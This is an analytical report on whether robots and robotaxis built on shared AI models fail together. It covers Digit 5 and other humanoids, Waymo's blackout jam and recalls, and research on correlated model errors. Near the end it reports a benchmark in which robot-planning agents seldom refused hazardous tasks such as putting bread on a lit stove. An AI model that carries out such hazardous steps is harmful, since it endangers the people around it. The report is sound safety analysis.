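Replacing the humanoid with the light arm would not prevent the drain cleaner injury, because that injury does not depend on the robot's strength. A site could add other protections, such as a locked cupboard, or a code on each container that a separate reader must approve before the robot pours. These are checks on what the object is, and somebody has to anticipate each hazard, which is realistic in a laboratory that handles forty chemicals but much less so in a home.

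So local controllers and safety functions can stop an error of meaning if it produces an abnormal speed, force or distance before it causes harm. That happens with the coffee cup but not with the drain cleaner.

### How mass, speed and reach change the harm

The sceptic's best point about severity is that one identical error can be trivial on one robot and dangerous on another. A moving robot's kinetic energy is

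energy = ½ × mass × speed².

Suppose the model sends four robots towards a person at 1.5 metres per second, the walking speed that the directory humanoid.guide lists for an earlier Digit. Atlas weighs 90 kilograms. The four-legged Spot weighs 43.5 kilograms (Boston Dynamics, 2023). The newest Digit, Digit 5, weighs 129 kilograms, according to 智东西's *Agility发布Digit 5人形机器人* (2026). Assume the light arm has 5 kilograms of moving parts.

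| Robot | Mass in motion | Kinetic energy | Energy that a head free to recoil could absorb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light arm | 5 kg (assumed) | 5.6 J | 2.7 J |
| Spot | 43.5 kg | 49 J | 4.6 J |
| Atlas | 90 kg | 101 J | 4.8 J |
| Digit 5 | 129 kg | 145 J | 4.9 J |

Digit 5 has 26 times the energy of the arm. If it pins someone against a wall, much of that energy can go into them unless the robot stops or gives way first.

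The last column covers a head that is free to move. It treats the head as a separate mass of 4.5 kilograms and replaces the robot's mass in the formula with

(robot's mass × head's mass) / (robot's mass + head's mass).

For a heavy robot, this is roughly the mass of the head, so Digit 5 delivers less than twice as much energy as the arm. Both columns are also based on the robot's whole moving mass, which overstates the harm when a humanoid only brushes someone with its hand. The sceptic is therefore right that bodies matter, but how much depends on whether the person can move away.

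Speed affects kinetic energy more than mass does because the energy rises with the square of speed. At 0.25 metres per second, Digit 5 has 4 joules of kinetic energy, less than the light arm has at 1.5 metres per second. A slow, heavy robot can still crush someone if its motors keep pushing, so it needs a force limit as well as a speed limit.

The people a robot can hurt depend partly on how far it can reach and move. An arm on a bench endangers only people who come within perhaps a metre of it, while a humanoid making the same error can walk down a corridor and endanger people there. 智东西 reports that Digit 5 can also work at a height of 2.2 metres. A 10-kilogram box dropped from that height would hit the floor with about 216 joules of kinetic energy, more than the robot itself has at walking pace.

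Part 1 of ISO's robot safety standard now sorts robots into two classes by their moving mass, maximum force and maximum speed, and sets the required level of safety for each class, according to IDEC, a manufacturer of safety components.

But differences in severity do not make failures independent. If the same fault sends a light arm and a humanoid towards people, both have failed. Injuries would be less severe on average in a mixed fleet than in a fleet of humanoids, which reduces total harm, but this benefit disappears for errors like the drain cleaner, where the robot's mass doesn't matter.

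### Can the protections share a fault?

The argument so far depends on safety functions failing for different reasons from the model. This assumption is more plausible for a fence or a simple distance scanner than for a safety function that has to recognise people.

Agility's earlier Digits had to work behind physical barriers. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that Digit 5 needs none, because it uses AI algorithms and new sensors to detect nearby people, then stops or sits down if necessary. In McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, an interview about Digit, the speaker says that an approaching humanoid has to recognise "I'm a human, not a stone pillar" before it powers off parts of itself. A distance scanner would stop the robot for the pillar too, so the operator loses some working time, but there is one less opportunity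 for a perceptual error.

Suppose a policy steers towards a person in one encounter in 1,000, and the detector misses one person in 1,000. If the two errors are independent, they coincide once in a million encounters. If the detector misses half the people the policy steers towards, they coincide once in 2,000. This could happen if both learned from similar images and neither recognises someone crouching behind a trolley. The detector would still do very well in a test on ordinary pedestrians. A better test would replay the situations in which the policy went wrong and count how often the detector missed the same person.

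Agility's operating record can't yet show whether local controllers and safety functions stop a model's errors. Claims Journal reports more than 65,000 hours of operation, but nearly all of them must have come from robots that needed barriers, so the record is mostly evidence about barriers.

Different robot makers may also buy the same safety system. In June, Nvidia (2026) announced Halos for Robotics, a package of safety hardware and software for industrial arms, humanoids and mobile robots, which it describes as "a single common safety architecture". Agility was the first robot maker to adopt parts of it, for its own system for detecting people. A defect in the shared parts could weaken protection on robots with different bodies and models. Nvidia also makes the GR00T models, so some robots could get both their model and their safety platform from one supplier.

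A shared supplier is only weak evidence of a shared fault. Software that checks timing and communications has little in common with a model that chooses movements, even if one company wrote both. A common platform also gets more scrutiny than each small maker could pay for. Nvidia runs an inspection lab for its Halos platform with more than 40 member companies, and outside bodies such as TÜV Rheinland make the final certification decisions. One part of Halos uses cameras mounted around the site, which could detect a person whom the robot's own cameras miss. The important question is whether one situation can defeat both the policy and the protection, and knowing who supplied them doesn't settle it.

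Robots that share no components may still follow the same safety rule. If every robot in a warehouse has to stop when a person comes within 3 metres, a fire alarm that sends workers into the aisles will stop all the robots at once. This simultaneous failure to work is usually harmless, but a row of stationary robots could block an exit, as stopped robotaxis have blocked traffic.

A limit that is wrong for some people would be wrong in every robot that uses it. IBF Solutions' *New edition of standards for robot safety and collaborative robots* notes that Europe has adopted both parts of ISO 10218 as European standards. The series assumes that the people present are working adults. If makers of household robots borrowed its contact limits, their products could all press too hard on a child, even if their models and bodies differed. A common rule prevents many mistakes by careless makers, which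 is probably worth more than the variety it removes, but it does not make the remaining mistakes independent.

### When the stop itself is dangerous

An arm fixed to a bench can usually stop safely by cutting its motor power and braking, but a robot that has to balance may fall over if it does the same. If Digit 5 toppled and its centre of mass dropped by 0.8 metres, the fall would release about 1,000 joules, seven times its kinetic energy at walking pace.

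Digit therefore uses a category 1 stop. The motors keep their power until the robot can come to rest without falling over, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. The stop thus depends on the balance controller, which may be the part that is failing. If a humanoid steps on spilled oil and slides towards a worker, the protective system correctly orders a stop, but the same oil denies the robot the firm footing it needs to carry out the order. Claims Journal adds that humanoids with legs are less predictable near people than similar robots on wheels, and a bigger safety risk.

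Existing standards leave a gap for industrial robots that need active control to stay upright, which a new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to cover. In the proposal for it, ISO pointed out that its standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing robots, that its standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, does not address the risks of moving around, and that its standard for service robots does not apply to industrial sites.

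In mid-2026, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* was still a committee draft at stage 30.20, which means that consultation on the draft had begun. The next version needs approval from at least 75% of the national bodies that vote, and a confirmation vote on a final draft follows (ISO, 2025). The Robot Report describes a framework from an expert group that wants measurable criteria for stability, standard tests, and rules for how a robot should behave when it falls. Without such criteria, it is hard to compare one maker's safe stop with another's.

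Research has not filled the gap either. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most focused on physical safety, but that the use of key safety standards lagged behind the technology.

Even when finished, ISO 25785-1 would not apply to homes, because it covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. China may act sooner. On 3 December 2026 its industry ministry opened a week-long consultation on plans for mandatory humanoid standards, including standards for mechanical and electrical safety, according to Xinhua's *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (2026). The ministry also plans an ethics standard in response to the spread of humanoids into elder care and childcare. Its planned rules include requiring the user's confirmation before any intimate physical contact.

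## Do different deployment sites keep failures apart?

Different sites keep failures separate when each robot encounters the trigger for a failure on its own and few sites contain that trigger. They help much less when many robots share a road or a building, when a power cut affects a whole city, or when the trigger is common, such as a school bus. Most of the evidence comes from robotaxis, because thousands of them run on shared software and their US operators report safety defects to a regulator.

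### Six robots in one shop

On 2 November 2026 the Chinese robot maker AgiBot put six humanoids to work in a Shanghai convenience store for 24 hours, with real customers and a live video stream. Some visitors made things difficult on purpose. According to TechSpot's *Six humanoid robots worked a 24-hour shift at a convenience store* (2026), they put obstacles in the robots' way and shook a container while a robot was trying to pick food out of it. All six robots were the same type, the Genie G2, but Gasgoo's *AgiBot's Convenience Store Test* (2026) lists a different job for each:

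| Robot | Job | Work done | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahao | Greeter | 683 greetings | Passed |
| Huobao | Clerk | 369 orders fetched | Passed |
| Kasha | Barista | 147 coffees | Passed |
| Dingjiang | Hot food | 126 meals | Passed, but sometimes dropped a corn cob |
| Juanwang | Shelf patrol | 277 patrols and restocks | Failed: too passive and too slow |
| Lengjie | Cleaner | 128 tables cleared | Failed: left its route and the shop |

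Juanwang did a lot of work but rarely took the initiative, and no single event explains its failure. Lengjie's failure was clearly triggered by a full rubbish bin. When it came to the bin during the night, it left its planned route and went out of the shop.

A full bin made one robot in the trial wander off. We can't tell from this trial whether different sites keep failures apart, because the robots worked at the same site with the same type of body and differed in their jobs. The barista robot had no bins to deal with, so we don't know whether a full one would have made it wander off too. Even if all six robots ran the same checkpoint, their different jobs would be enough to explain why they failed differently.

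Six cleaning robots in six shops would be a better test. Bins fill up at different hours in different shops, so a shared fault would probably send the robots astray on different nights, causing repeated failures but not simultaneous ones. The sites could still affect the outcome, since a locked door would have kept Lengjie inside.

TechSpot also points out that the report on the trial doesn't say whether the robots had human help. If staff stepped in whenever a robot hesitated, the results would leave out any hesitation that several robots shared.

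AgiBot's robots did much better in a factory. In June, AGIBOT (2026) reported a 99.99% success rate over 64,828 tasks on a tablet maker's quality-inspection line, or about six failures. Ren Guanghui, a vice president at AgiBot, considers factories relatively fixed. Gasgoo points out that in a shop, even a customer walking past the camera can invalidate what the robot has just worked out. A factory contains few triggers for failure apart from the slow drift of cameras and fixtures. This advantage comes from controlling the site and would remain even if every factory looked the same.

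Robots in one place can also cause each other's failures. In Ren's example, a robot restocking a shelf blocks the spot where another collects orders, which delays a string of deliveries. The second robot fails even though it has no fault itself.

### How many robots meet the trigger together?

A trigger can be local and still reach many robots. Suppose a fleet of 1,000 robots has a shared fault, and each robot meets the trigger on one day in 100. The fleet then averages 10 failures a day, but the pattern depends on how many robots meet the trigger together:

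| How robots meet the trigger | Most days | Bad days |
|---|---|---|
| Each robot separately, as in private homes | About 10 failures | Rarely more than 20 |
| All 50 robots at a site together, with 20 sites | None | 50, occasionally 100 |
| The whole fleet together | None | 1,000 |

The numbers are invented, but they show why knowing that sites differ isn't enough. A repair crew that can handle 20 failures a day would keep up with the robots in private homes, but it would be overwhelmed about one day in five if the robots worked in groups of 50, even though the 20 sites were independent of each other.

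Robots in different homes and warehouses don't always fail independently. A thousand kitchens have different tables and glasses, but those in one city share an electricity grid, a mobile network and the weather.

### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025 a power cut left about 130,000 customers of the utility PG&E without electricity in San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark along major streets, police directed traffic by hand, and the city's emergency department advised people to stay at home. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, an account by Alphabet's robotaxi company, puts the affected area at nearly a third of the city. It describes roughly this sequence:

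1. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where every vehicle stops and then takes its turn.
2. Occasionally a car asks a person at Waymo to confirm its choice before it crosses.
3. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, and their requests for confirmation came in a sudden spike.
4. The staff fell behind. Some cars waited for an answer and added to the congestion on streets that were already jammed.
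5. Waymo paused the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

This failure required a rule that all the cars shared, a trigger that reached many of them, and a single support team. Waymo had introduced the rule, which required confirmation checks, in its early days out of caution. The checks had worked in smaller outages, so the rule and the team were adequate when the trigger affected few cars. Under a different rule, the cars would have sent fewer requests and might have crossed without waiting. The same requests would have delayed each car by a few seconds if the support team had had enough staff.

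An outage can turn abruptly from a nuisance into a jam as it gets larger. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the team can answer 60 requests an hour and normally gets 20. If a small outage doubles the requests to 40, no lasting backlog forms. If a large one raises them to 80, the backlog grows by 20 an hour, so after three hours 60 cars are waiting and a new request takes an hour to answer. This happens even though each car is no more likely than before to need help at a dark signal.

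In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law scholar Smith noticed from pictures that some robotaxis were blocking others. To clear such a jam, staff may have to free particular cars first, which is hard if the system treats every car as independent. Before Waymo published its account, Smith speculated about three causes: a loss of wireless communication, cars rejecting the advice they received, and a poor system for sorting requests when there were too many. Waymo's explanation fits the third best, but the company confirmed only that a backlog formed and didn't explain how staff sorted the requests.

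Smith also criticises how the industry thinks about stopping. Engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for the state an automated vehicle enters when it can't continue, and he wants a minimum standard for what counts as one. One car pausing in a live lane may be fairly safe, but many cars doing so on the same evening can hold up an ambulance.

The cars correctly recognised the dark traffic lights as dark, which is the most important detail for the argument about shared models. Waymo's account therefore gives no sign of a semantic or perceptual error. The failure came from a cautious rule and a shortage of staff. Different cameras would not have helped, because a dark signal looks dark from any angle. Having several companies might have helped if their rules differed, but dividing the same cars and staff between companies with the same rule would not have shortened the wait.

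Waymo's remedy also applied to the whole fleet. It began giving the cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce the number of requests, but the cars now all rely on the same source, which could be late or wrong.

### The Wuhan stoppage

On 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in Wuhan. Whether this had anything to do with a shared model depends on why the cars stopped. The number of stopped cars doesn't identify the cause, even though the event looks like the San Francisco jam.

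If a cloud service failed, the cars lost something they all depended on, which could also happen to robots with completely different models that rented the same service. If a software update failed, the cars shared a fault that might have had nothing to do with how they interpret a street. A shared model could have misjudged the scene only if a hundred cars in different places had a common trigger in view, like the dark signals in San Francisco. Without one, a cloud failure or a bad update is the more plausible explanation.

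The cars' logs could settle whether a failed service caused the Wuhan stoppage. They would show whether each car lost its connection before it stopped, which software version it was running, and what its cameras had in view. Until the logs or an equally detailed explanation rule out a failed service, the stoppage should count as evidence about shared infrastructure, not about shared errors of meaning or perception.

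### One error in many places

Recalls are better evidence of repeated failures. When a US company recalls vehicles, it files a report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). For robotaxis, the remedy is usually a software update or a restriction on where the cars may drive. A recall covers every car with the defect, including cars that never failed.

The table lists six recalls by Waymo and Amazon-owned Zoox. The figures come from the companies' filings, except the figures for closed freeway lanes, which come from Rivers (2026), *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

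| Company and fault | Cars recalled | Known events | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox: crossing lane lines near junctions | 332 | 62, August to December 2025 | No collisions |
| Waymo: moving off too early near school buses | 3,067 | At least 13, September to November 2025 | No collisions |
| Waymo: slowing but not stopping for floodwater | 3,791 | 1, on 20 April 2026 | No injuries |
| Waymo: entering freeway construction zones | 3,871 | At least 13, April and May 2026 | None mentioned |
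| Zoox: not detecting heavy smoke | 105 | 1, on 20 June 2026 | No injuries |
| Waymo: entering closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | 11, October and November 2026 | No collisions or injuries |

Waymo's school bus recall is the clearest example of a shared semantic error. In the US, drivers must stay behind or opposite a stopped school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm is out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains how Waymo's cars broke this rule. The cars already had a feature that kept them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A software release that reached much of the fleet in mid-September 2025 then changed how they predicted other road users' behavior. After that, a car would sometimes stop correctly for a school bus, then drive on because its software classified the car as being in the bus's way.

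The first known event came on 22 September, within days of the broad release. Police and other authorities later issued 12 citations. The cars had detected the bus, so a better camera would probably not have helped. Operating in another city would probably not have helped either, because nearly every American city has school buses. Differences between sites spread the errors over about eight weeks but didn't stop different cars from making the same mistake.

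The shared software also made the repair quick. Waymo decided on 30 October to release a fix ahead of its normal schedule, and every affected car had it by 17 November. If 20 companies had each introduced this fault, each would have had to find and fix it.

The two recalls that each involved a single event support the sceptic more. In the floodwater case, the car was empty. The event happened in San Antonio during severe weather, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) says the car detected the water and slowed down, but kept going. The smoke case happened in Las Vegas, according to Quartz (2026). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) says an empty Zoox car drove into a fire scene that was hidden by heavy smoke and had no cones around it, then braked hard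 and stopped. A remote worker guided it back out. Zoox looked for similar events and found none.

In both cases, one car encountered a rare trigger and the rest of the fleet did not. The companies still recalled every car because they expected the others to behave the same way in that situation. That expectation is reasonable, but they inferred it from the shared software and had not observed a second car doing the same thing. A trigger can also affect many cars at once, as when a storm floods many roads in one afternoon or a wildfire fills a whole city with smoke. Waymo responded to that possibility on the day of the flood by restricting where and when its entire fleet could drive.

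NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025) attributes Zoox's 62 lane crossings to several causes, including double-parked vehicles that the software had mislabelled, unexpected route changes, and clumsy attempts to avoid blocking cross traffic. The events look alike because each ended with a car across a line, but they came from several faults in one piece of software, and fixing one would have left the others. Zoox's first update, in November, dealt with only some of them.

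### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's trouble with closed freeway lanes shows what happens when the site changes, when several cars share a site, and when the company tries to repair the fault. The first part of the story comes from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026):

- On 11 April 2026 there was one event in Phoenix, and on 19 April there were five more, in which cars drove past signs closing a ramp and into a planned construction zone. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it improved how the cars learned about closures.
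- On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo restricted freeway driving again.
- Between 16 and 29 June Waymo updated every car that could drive without a person. The new software was better at recognising construction zones, gave them more weight against other hazards, and slowed the car when it might be in one.

The problem then recurred, and Rivers counts eight more incidents between 1 October and 6 November. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Waymo updated the software again on 6 November to keep its cars away from closed lanes, but that three cars entered coned-off lanes a few days later. The next day, another tried to get past police cars that were holding back traffic. California then banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and the company withdrew freeway trips nationwide.

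These reports describe 24 entries into closed lanes or construction zones. Fifteen of them happened on three days, which had three, five and seven entries. If 24 events were scattered at random between 11 April and 9 November, the chance of any day having three or more would be about one in 20. The most likely explanation is that several cars came to the same closure and reacted in the same way, although the reports don't confirm this.

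So the failures were not independent, probably partly because the cars shared sites. A closed freeway lane is a local trigger, but every Waymo car that uses that stretch can run into it. A similar fault in a household robot would be less likely to produce a cluster of failures, because a kitchen has room for only one or two robots. Fifty humanoids in a warehouse could all run into the same trigger, as the cars on the freeway can.

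It is less certain that the cars had the same fault in Phoenix and the Bay Area. In Phoenix they didn't recognise the closure signs. In the Bay Area, according to the filing, they gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. Giving too much weight to other hazards would be a mistake of judgement rather than recognition, so the two places may have exposed different weaknesses in one system. That would support the sceptic only to a limited extent, because the whole fleet had both weaknesses.

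### Different streets, similar cars

The sceptic's argument relies on differences in bodies, sensors, controllers and sites together, and robotaxis provide evidence about little more than differences between sites. Waymo's cars drive in different cities and weather, but one company builds their software and decides when they should ask for help. Repeated errors in such a fleet don't show that robots from different makers, with different arms and cameras, would make the same errors.

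Two of the recalls come close to a comparison of hardware. Zoox's lane-crossing recall covers both its purpose-built robotaxis and ordinary cars fitted with its system and carrying a test driver, but the filing doesn't say how many of the 62 events involved each kind. Waymo's construction-zone recall covered only its fifth-generation driving system, because no other could drive on freeways without a human driver. By the autumn, sixth-generation cars were entering closed lanes too, according to Wilkins. Newer hardware evidently didn't remove the problem, but only a count of events per mile for each generation would show whether it made them less frequent.

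A fleet can repeat the same mistakes and still cause less harm than the drivers it replaces. In the San Francisco and Wuhan failures, which involved the most cars at once, the cars stopped. In the recalls, cars moved when they should have stopped or gone elsewhere, which is potentially more dangerous, but at most seven are known to have done so on one day, and none of the filings mentions an injury. Waymo's overall record also appears to be good. Rivers cites the company's figure of 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers.

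That record may not carry over to other robots. A robotaxi that detects a pedestrian can brake even if it has misinterpreted everything else, and Waymo stresses that its cars could still detect and avoid people while they passed school buses. Braking would not prevent a household error like the drain cleaner in the drinking cup. Repeats of such an error would also be much harder to notice, because homes have no equivalent of police traffic citations to record them.

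Using robots from different makers doesn't guarantee independent failures either. *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (Reuters, July 2026) reported that the top US official for car safety, addressing self-driving companies in general, saw a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles getting in the way of police and other emergency workers. Zoox and Waymo use different cars and different software, and both have had trouble at emergency scenes. Their faults may well be unrelated, but both are exposed when police or other emergency workers temporarily change the rules of the road.

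## Which errors follow a model from one robot to another?

Errors about what an object is or what an instruction means are the most likely to follow a model from robot to robot, because the model interprets the scene before it works out a movement for a particular body. Fine-tuning can remove such an error, but only if the new training data exposes it. There is good evidence that separate language models share mistakes, but the evidence for robots is more indirect. There appears to be no published test of whether one model misidentifies the same object when it controls two different robots.

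### How two robots inherit one misreading

Suppose someone asks a robot for a cup of water, and the nearest jug contains drain cleaner. *GR00T N1* (2025) and *Contact-Aware Modality Augmentation for Fine-Tuning Robot Foundation Policies* (2025) describe how Nvidia's GR00T design would handle the request:

1. A vision-language model turns the camera image and the instruction into features, which are long lists of numbers that represent the objects in view and the task.
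2. A separate encoder for each type of body turns the robot's own state, such as its joint angles, into numbers too.
3. An action module combines the two and produces movements for that body.

In symbols, this is

features = f(image, instruction)

movement = g(features, robot's state),

where f is the same for every robot on the checkpoint and g depends on the body. If f gives the same features for drain cleaner as for water, g gives the same movement for both. A one-armed robot and a humanoid will move differently, but they will both pour drain cleaner.

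This argument has some gaps. Fine-tuning may change f, and the robots' cameras may supply different images. Two objects also rarely have identical features, and an action module could learn to use a small difference in those features.

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) point out in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* that the action modules of GR00T N1.7 and π0.5 have access to the scene only through the vision-language model. Their ability to connect words with things in view therefore comes entirely from that model, as shaped by pretraining and fine-tuning.

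In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested how strongly these features steer a robot. While a robot worked on one task, they replaced the features that its action module received with features from another task. The arm ended up nearer the other task's object in 109 of 200 attempts with π0.5 and in 121 of 200 with GR00T N1.7. This never happened when they left the original features in place. The robots never completed the other task, perhaps because the substituted features did not change as the arm moved. The experiment did not compare robots with different bodies.

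The closest test of one encoder feeding several different systems comes from image generation. Tong, Jones and Steinhardt (2023), in *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models*, looked for pairs of sentences that differ in meaning but get nearly the same features from CLIP, a widely used model that encodes text and images. "A shelf with a few books" and "a shelf with many books" are one such pair. They found 14 general patterns of failure, including trouble with negation and spatial relations, and used them to write new pairs. Five image generators made errors on 80.0% of these pairs, compared with 20.5% of the pairs from a baseline method.

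So errors in a shared encoder can affect quite different products. A robot has an advantage over an image generator because it gets new images as it moves and might see the label on the jug from another angle.

### What does fine-tuning change?

If a maker trains only the action module, the features don't change. Training the whole model can change them, but a thousand demonstrations of towel folding would not teach the model to tell drain cleaner from water.

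Chen and colleagues give a more general version of this argument. In the demonstrations they studied, each instruction nearly always went with similar movements, so a model could fit the data by treating the instruction as the cue for a memorised movement, without working out what the scene required. They tested this with 381 altered tasks. π0.5 fell back on familiar behaviour in 69% of them, and GR00T N1.7 in 73%. For example, π0.5 could cleanly grasp a bowl and put it on a cabinet when the instruction was to put a plate there.

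More data of the same kind did not solve the problem. Success on tasks that needed a different movement stayed at least 34 percentage points below success on familiar tasks, whether Chen and colleagues used a quarter of the original demonstrations or all of them. They improved success by recording demonstrations in which the same instruction required different movements in different layouts, and training on them in pairs. On a real UR5e arm, this raised success at new positions from 3 to 35 out of 40, with the same number of demonstrations.

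Fine-tuning can fix a semantic error if the robot's maker knows what to demonstrate. Adapting a model to a new body takes much less data. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) reports that Google's on-device model typically needs fewer than 200 examples to adapt to a new two-armed robot. That is probably too few to change how the model interprets most household objects.

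Fine-tuning also adds errors. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave three fine-tuned models new instructions in familiar scenes. π0.5 touched the correct object 30.8% of the time and the object from its training task 65.6% of the time. OpenVLA-OFT, which has a different design, did worse, touching the correct object 4.7% of the time and the training object 83.6% of the time. With no instruction, π0.5 still completed the training task 51.7% of the time.

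These models learned the same habit from the same benchmark's demonstrations, despite their different designs. A shared dataset can thus produce a shared error without a shared foundation model. But if makers fine-tuned one foundation model on different demonstrations, their robots would probably learn different habits, as the sceptic expects. One maker's robots might reach for the mug and another's for the bowl. All the robots that run one maker's policy would still share such errors.

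### Do AI systems with shared parts fail on the same cases?

*Picking on the Same Person* was the first test of what it calls the component-sharing hypothesis, which predicts that systems with common data or models will tend to fail the same people. It measures overlap as

observed share of people whom every system fails / share expected if failures were independent.

If two systems each fail 10% of people, independence predicts that both will fail 1%. If both fail 3%, the ratio is 3.

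The researchers first tested shared data, mainly with credit and census records. They trained systems either on the same records or on separate records from the same source. The errors of systems trained on the same records generally overlapped more, though not in every case.

The results for shared models were mixed. One experiment used photographs of celebrities to train pairs of systems, with one system detecting earrings and the other necklaces. The researchers trained some pairs from scratch and built others on CLIP. The hypothesis predicted that the pairs trained from scratch would overlap least, but they overlapped most. The researchers suspect that both systems in these pairs learned the quirks of the single photo collection, while CLIP's much broader training partly protected the others.

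The overlap in errors also depended on how CLIP was adapted. Pairs of models that kept CLIP's features fixed and trained only a simple classifier on top had more overlap than pairs that fine-tuned the whole model. Fixed features also gave the most overlap in tests on text. Those tests compared groups of people because the datasets had no individuals in common. But a method that changed only 0.08% of the weights gave about as little overlap as full fine-tuning, so how much of a model a maker retrains is a poor guide to how many of its errors remain.

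These results suggest that robots built on a broad foundation model could fail in less similar ways than robots whose makers all trained from scratch on one narrow public dataset. Robots would probably share more errors if their makers kept the foundation model's features fixed than if they fine-tuned them.

Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, looked more directly at systems fine-tuned from one foundation model. They fine-tuned eight image models on four image datasets, and eight language models on four text datasets. A foundation model that did well on one dataset tended to do well on others. For example, two versions of the image model VGG had lower error rates than two versions of ResNet on every image dataset. The pattern was weaker between sorting news articles and the other text tasks, which mostly involved judging sentiment or emotion.

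This shows that the quality of a foundation model carries over, but it doesn't show that specific mistakes do. Li and colleagues compared average error rates on different datasets, not errors on the same cases. They also adapted the image models by training only one small layer on top, so their results may not apply when makers retrain much more of the model.

Researchers can compare language models' individual mistakes on a large scale. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) took answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards and counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. The last row of the table is calculated from their regression results.

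| | Hugging Face leaderboard | Helm leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions per model | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer when both models are wrong | 42.3% | 60% |
| Rate if models chose wrong answers at random | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Change if both come from the same company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Change if both have the same base architecture | +7.6 points | – |
| Change if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

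The effects of company and architecture support the component-sharing hypothesis on a much larger scale than in 2022. But more accurate models agreed more on their wrong answers even after Kim and colleagues accounted for what the models had in common. On HELM, accuracy had a far larger effect than sharing a developer. A robot maker that buys the best models from two companies may therefore get less variety in their errors than it expects.

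A higher agreement rate doesn't mean that better models cause more shared failures, because the rate covers only questions that both models got wrong, and accurate models get fewer wrong. If each model is wrong on 4% of questions, both can be wrong on at most 4%, however often their wrong answers match.

Some connections between models are also hard for outsiders to see. When a Google model and one from the company Writer were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking them.

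Models that have nothing in common can still choose the same wrong answer because it is tempting, so comparing their agreement with random choice can overstate how related their errors are. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this. For each pair among 38 models, they used the other 36 to estimate how likely models in general are to choose each wrong answer to a question.

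They then asked whether models that write differently also fail differently. Their measure uses file compression, because two texts with common patterns take up less space when a program compresses them together:

distance = [C(xy) − smaller of C(x) and C(y)] / larger of C(x) and C(y),

where C(x) is the compressed size of text x, and xy is the two texts joined. If two texts take up 100 bytes each and 180 bytes together, their distance is 0.8. If they take up only 130 bytes together, it is 0.3. Tieman and Markou then removed the part of this distance that came from how often each character appeared, which left differences in how the models arranged their text.

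Every model answered 100 open-ended prompts 50 times. Pairs of models whose answers differed more by this measure had less correlated failures on all ten sets of separate test questions. The average rank correlation between difference in answers and correlated failure was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122), after accounting for the models' abilities and how similar their answers were in meaning. Excess agreement on wrong answers was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and about half that, 0.086, for the least similar.

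The relationship is modest, and nobody has yet shown that choosing models this way makes a group more reliable. The relationship does suggest that some mixtures are better than others. Putting the same model in a different body would not remove this kind of similarity.

### What have robot tests found?

Most of the direct evidence about semantic errors in robots comes from semantic-safety benchmarks, which test whether a model makes safe choices given what objects and people are around the robot. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV is one of the best known. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) reported that models from Google and OpenAI both scored about 90% on the questions in ASIMOV's first version that were based on hospital injury reports.

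Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, built a harder version and looked for weaknesses that model families share. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the likely injury in written scenarios 92.3% of the time on average. The researchers also described a robot's physical limits and asked models to point to objects in a picture that the robot could handle. The models broke the stated limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases, and the best of them had the most trouble with gripper limits. In one example, all three leading models picked an unsafe place for a simple clamp to grasp an unbalanced object.

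That example is a shared semantic error, but these violation rates don't show how often models erred on the same pictures.

Models that fail often enough must fail on some of the same tasks. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, describes a test of eight robot-planning agents on tasks such as putting bread directly on a stove and turning the stove on. Even the most cautious agent refused only 10% of the explicitly hazardous tasks. Any two agents must therefore both have failed to refuse at least 80% of these tasks, and all eight must have failed to refuse at least 20%. Their failures could still be uncorrelated, since two independent agents with 90% failure rates would fail together on 81% of tasks. Whatever the correlation, replacing one of these agents with another would have given little protection.

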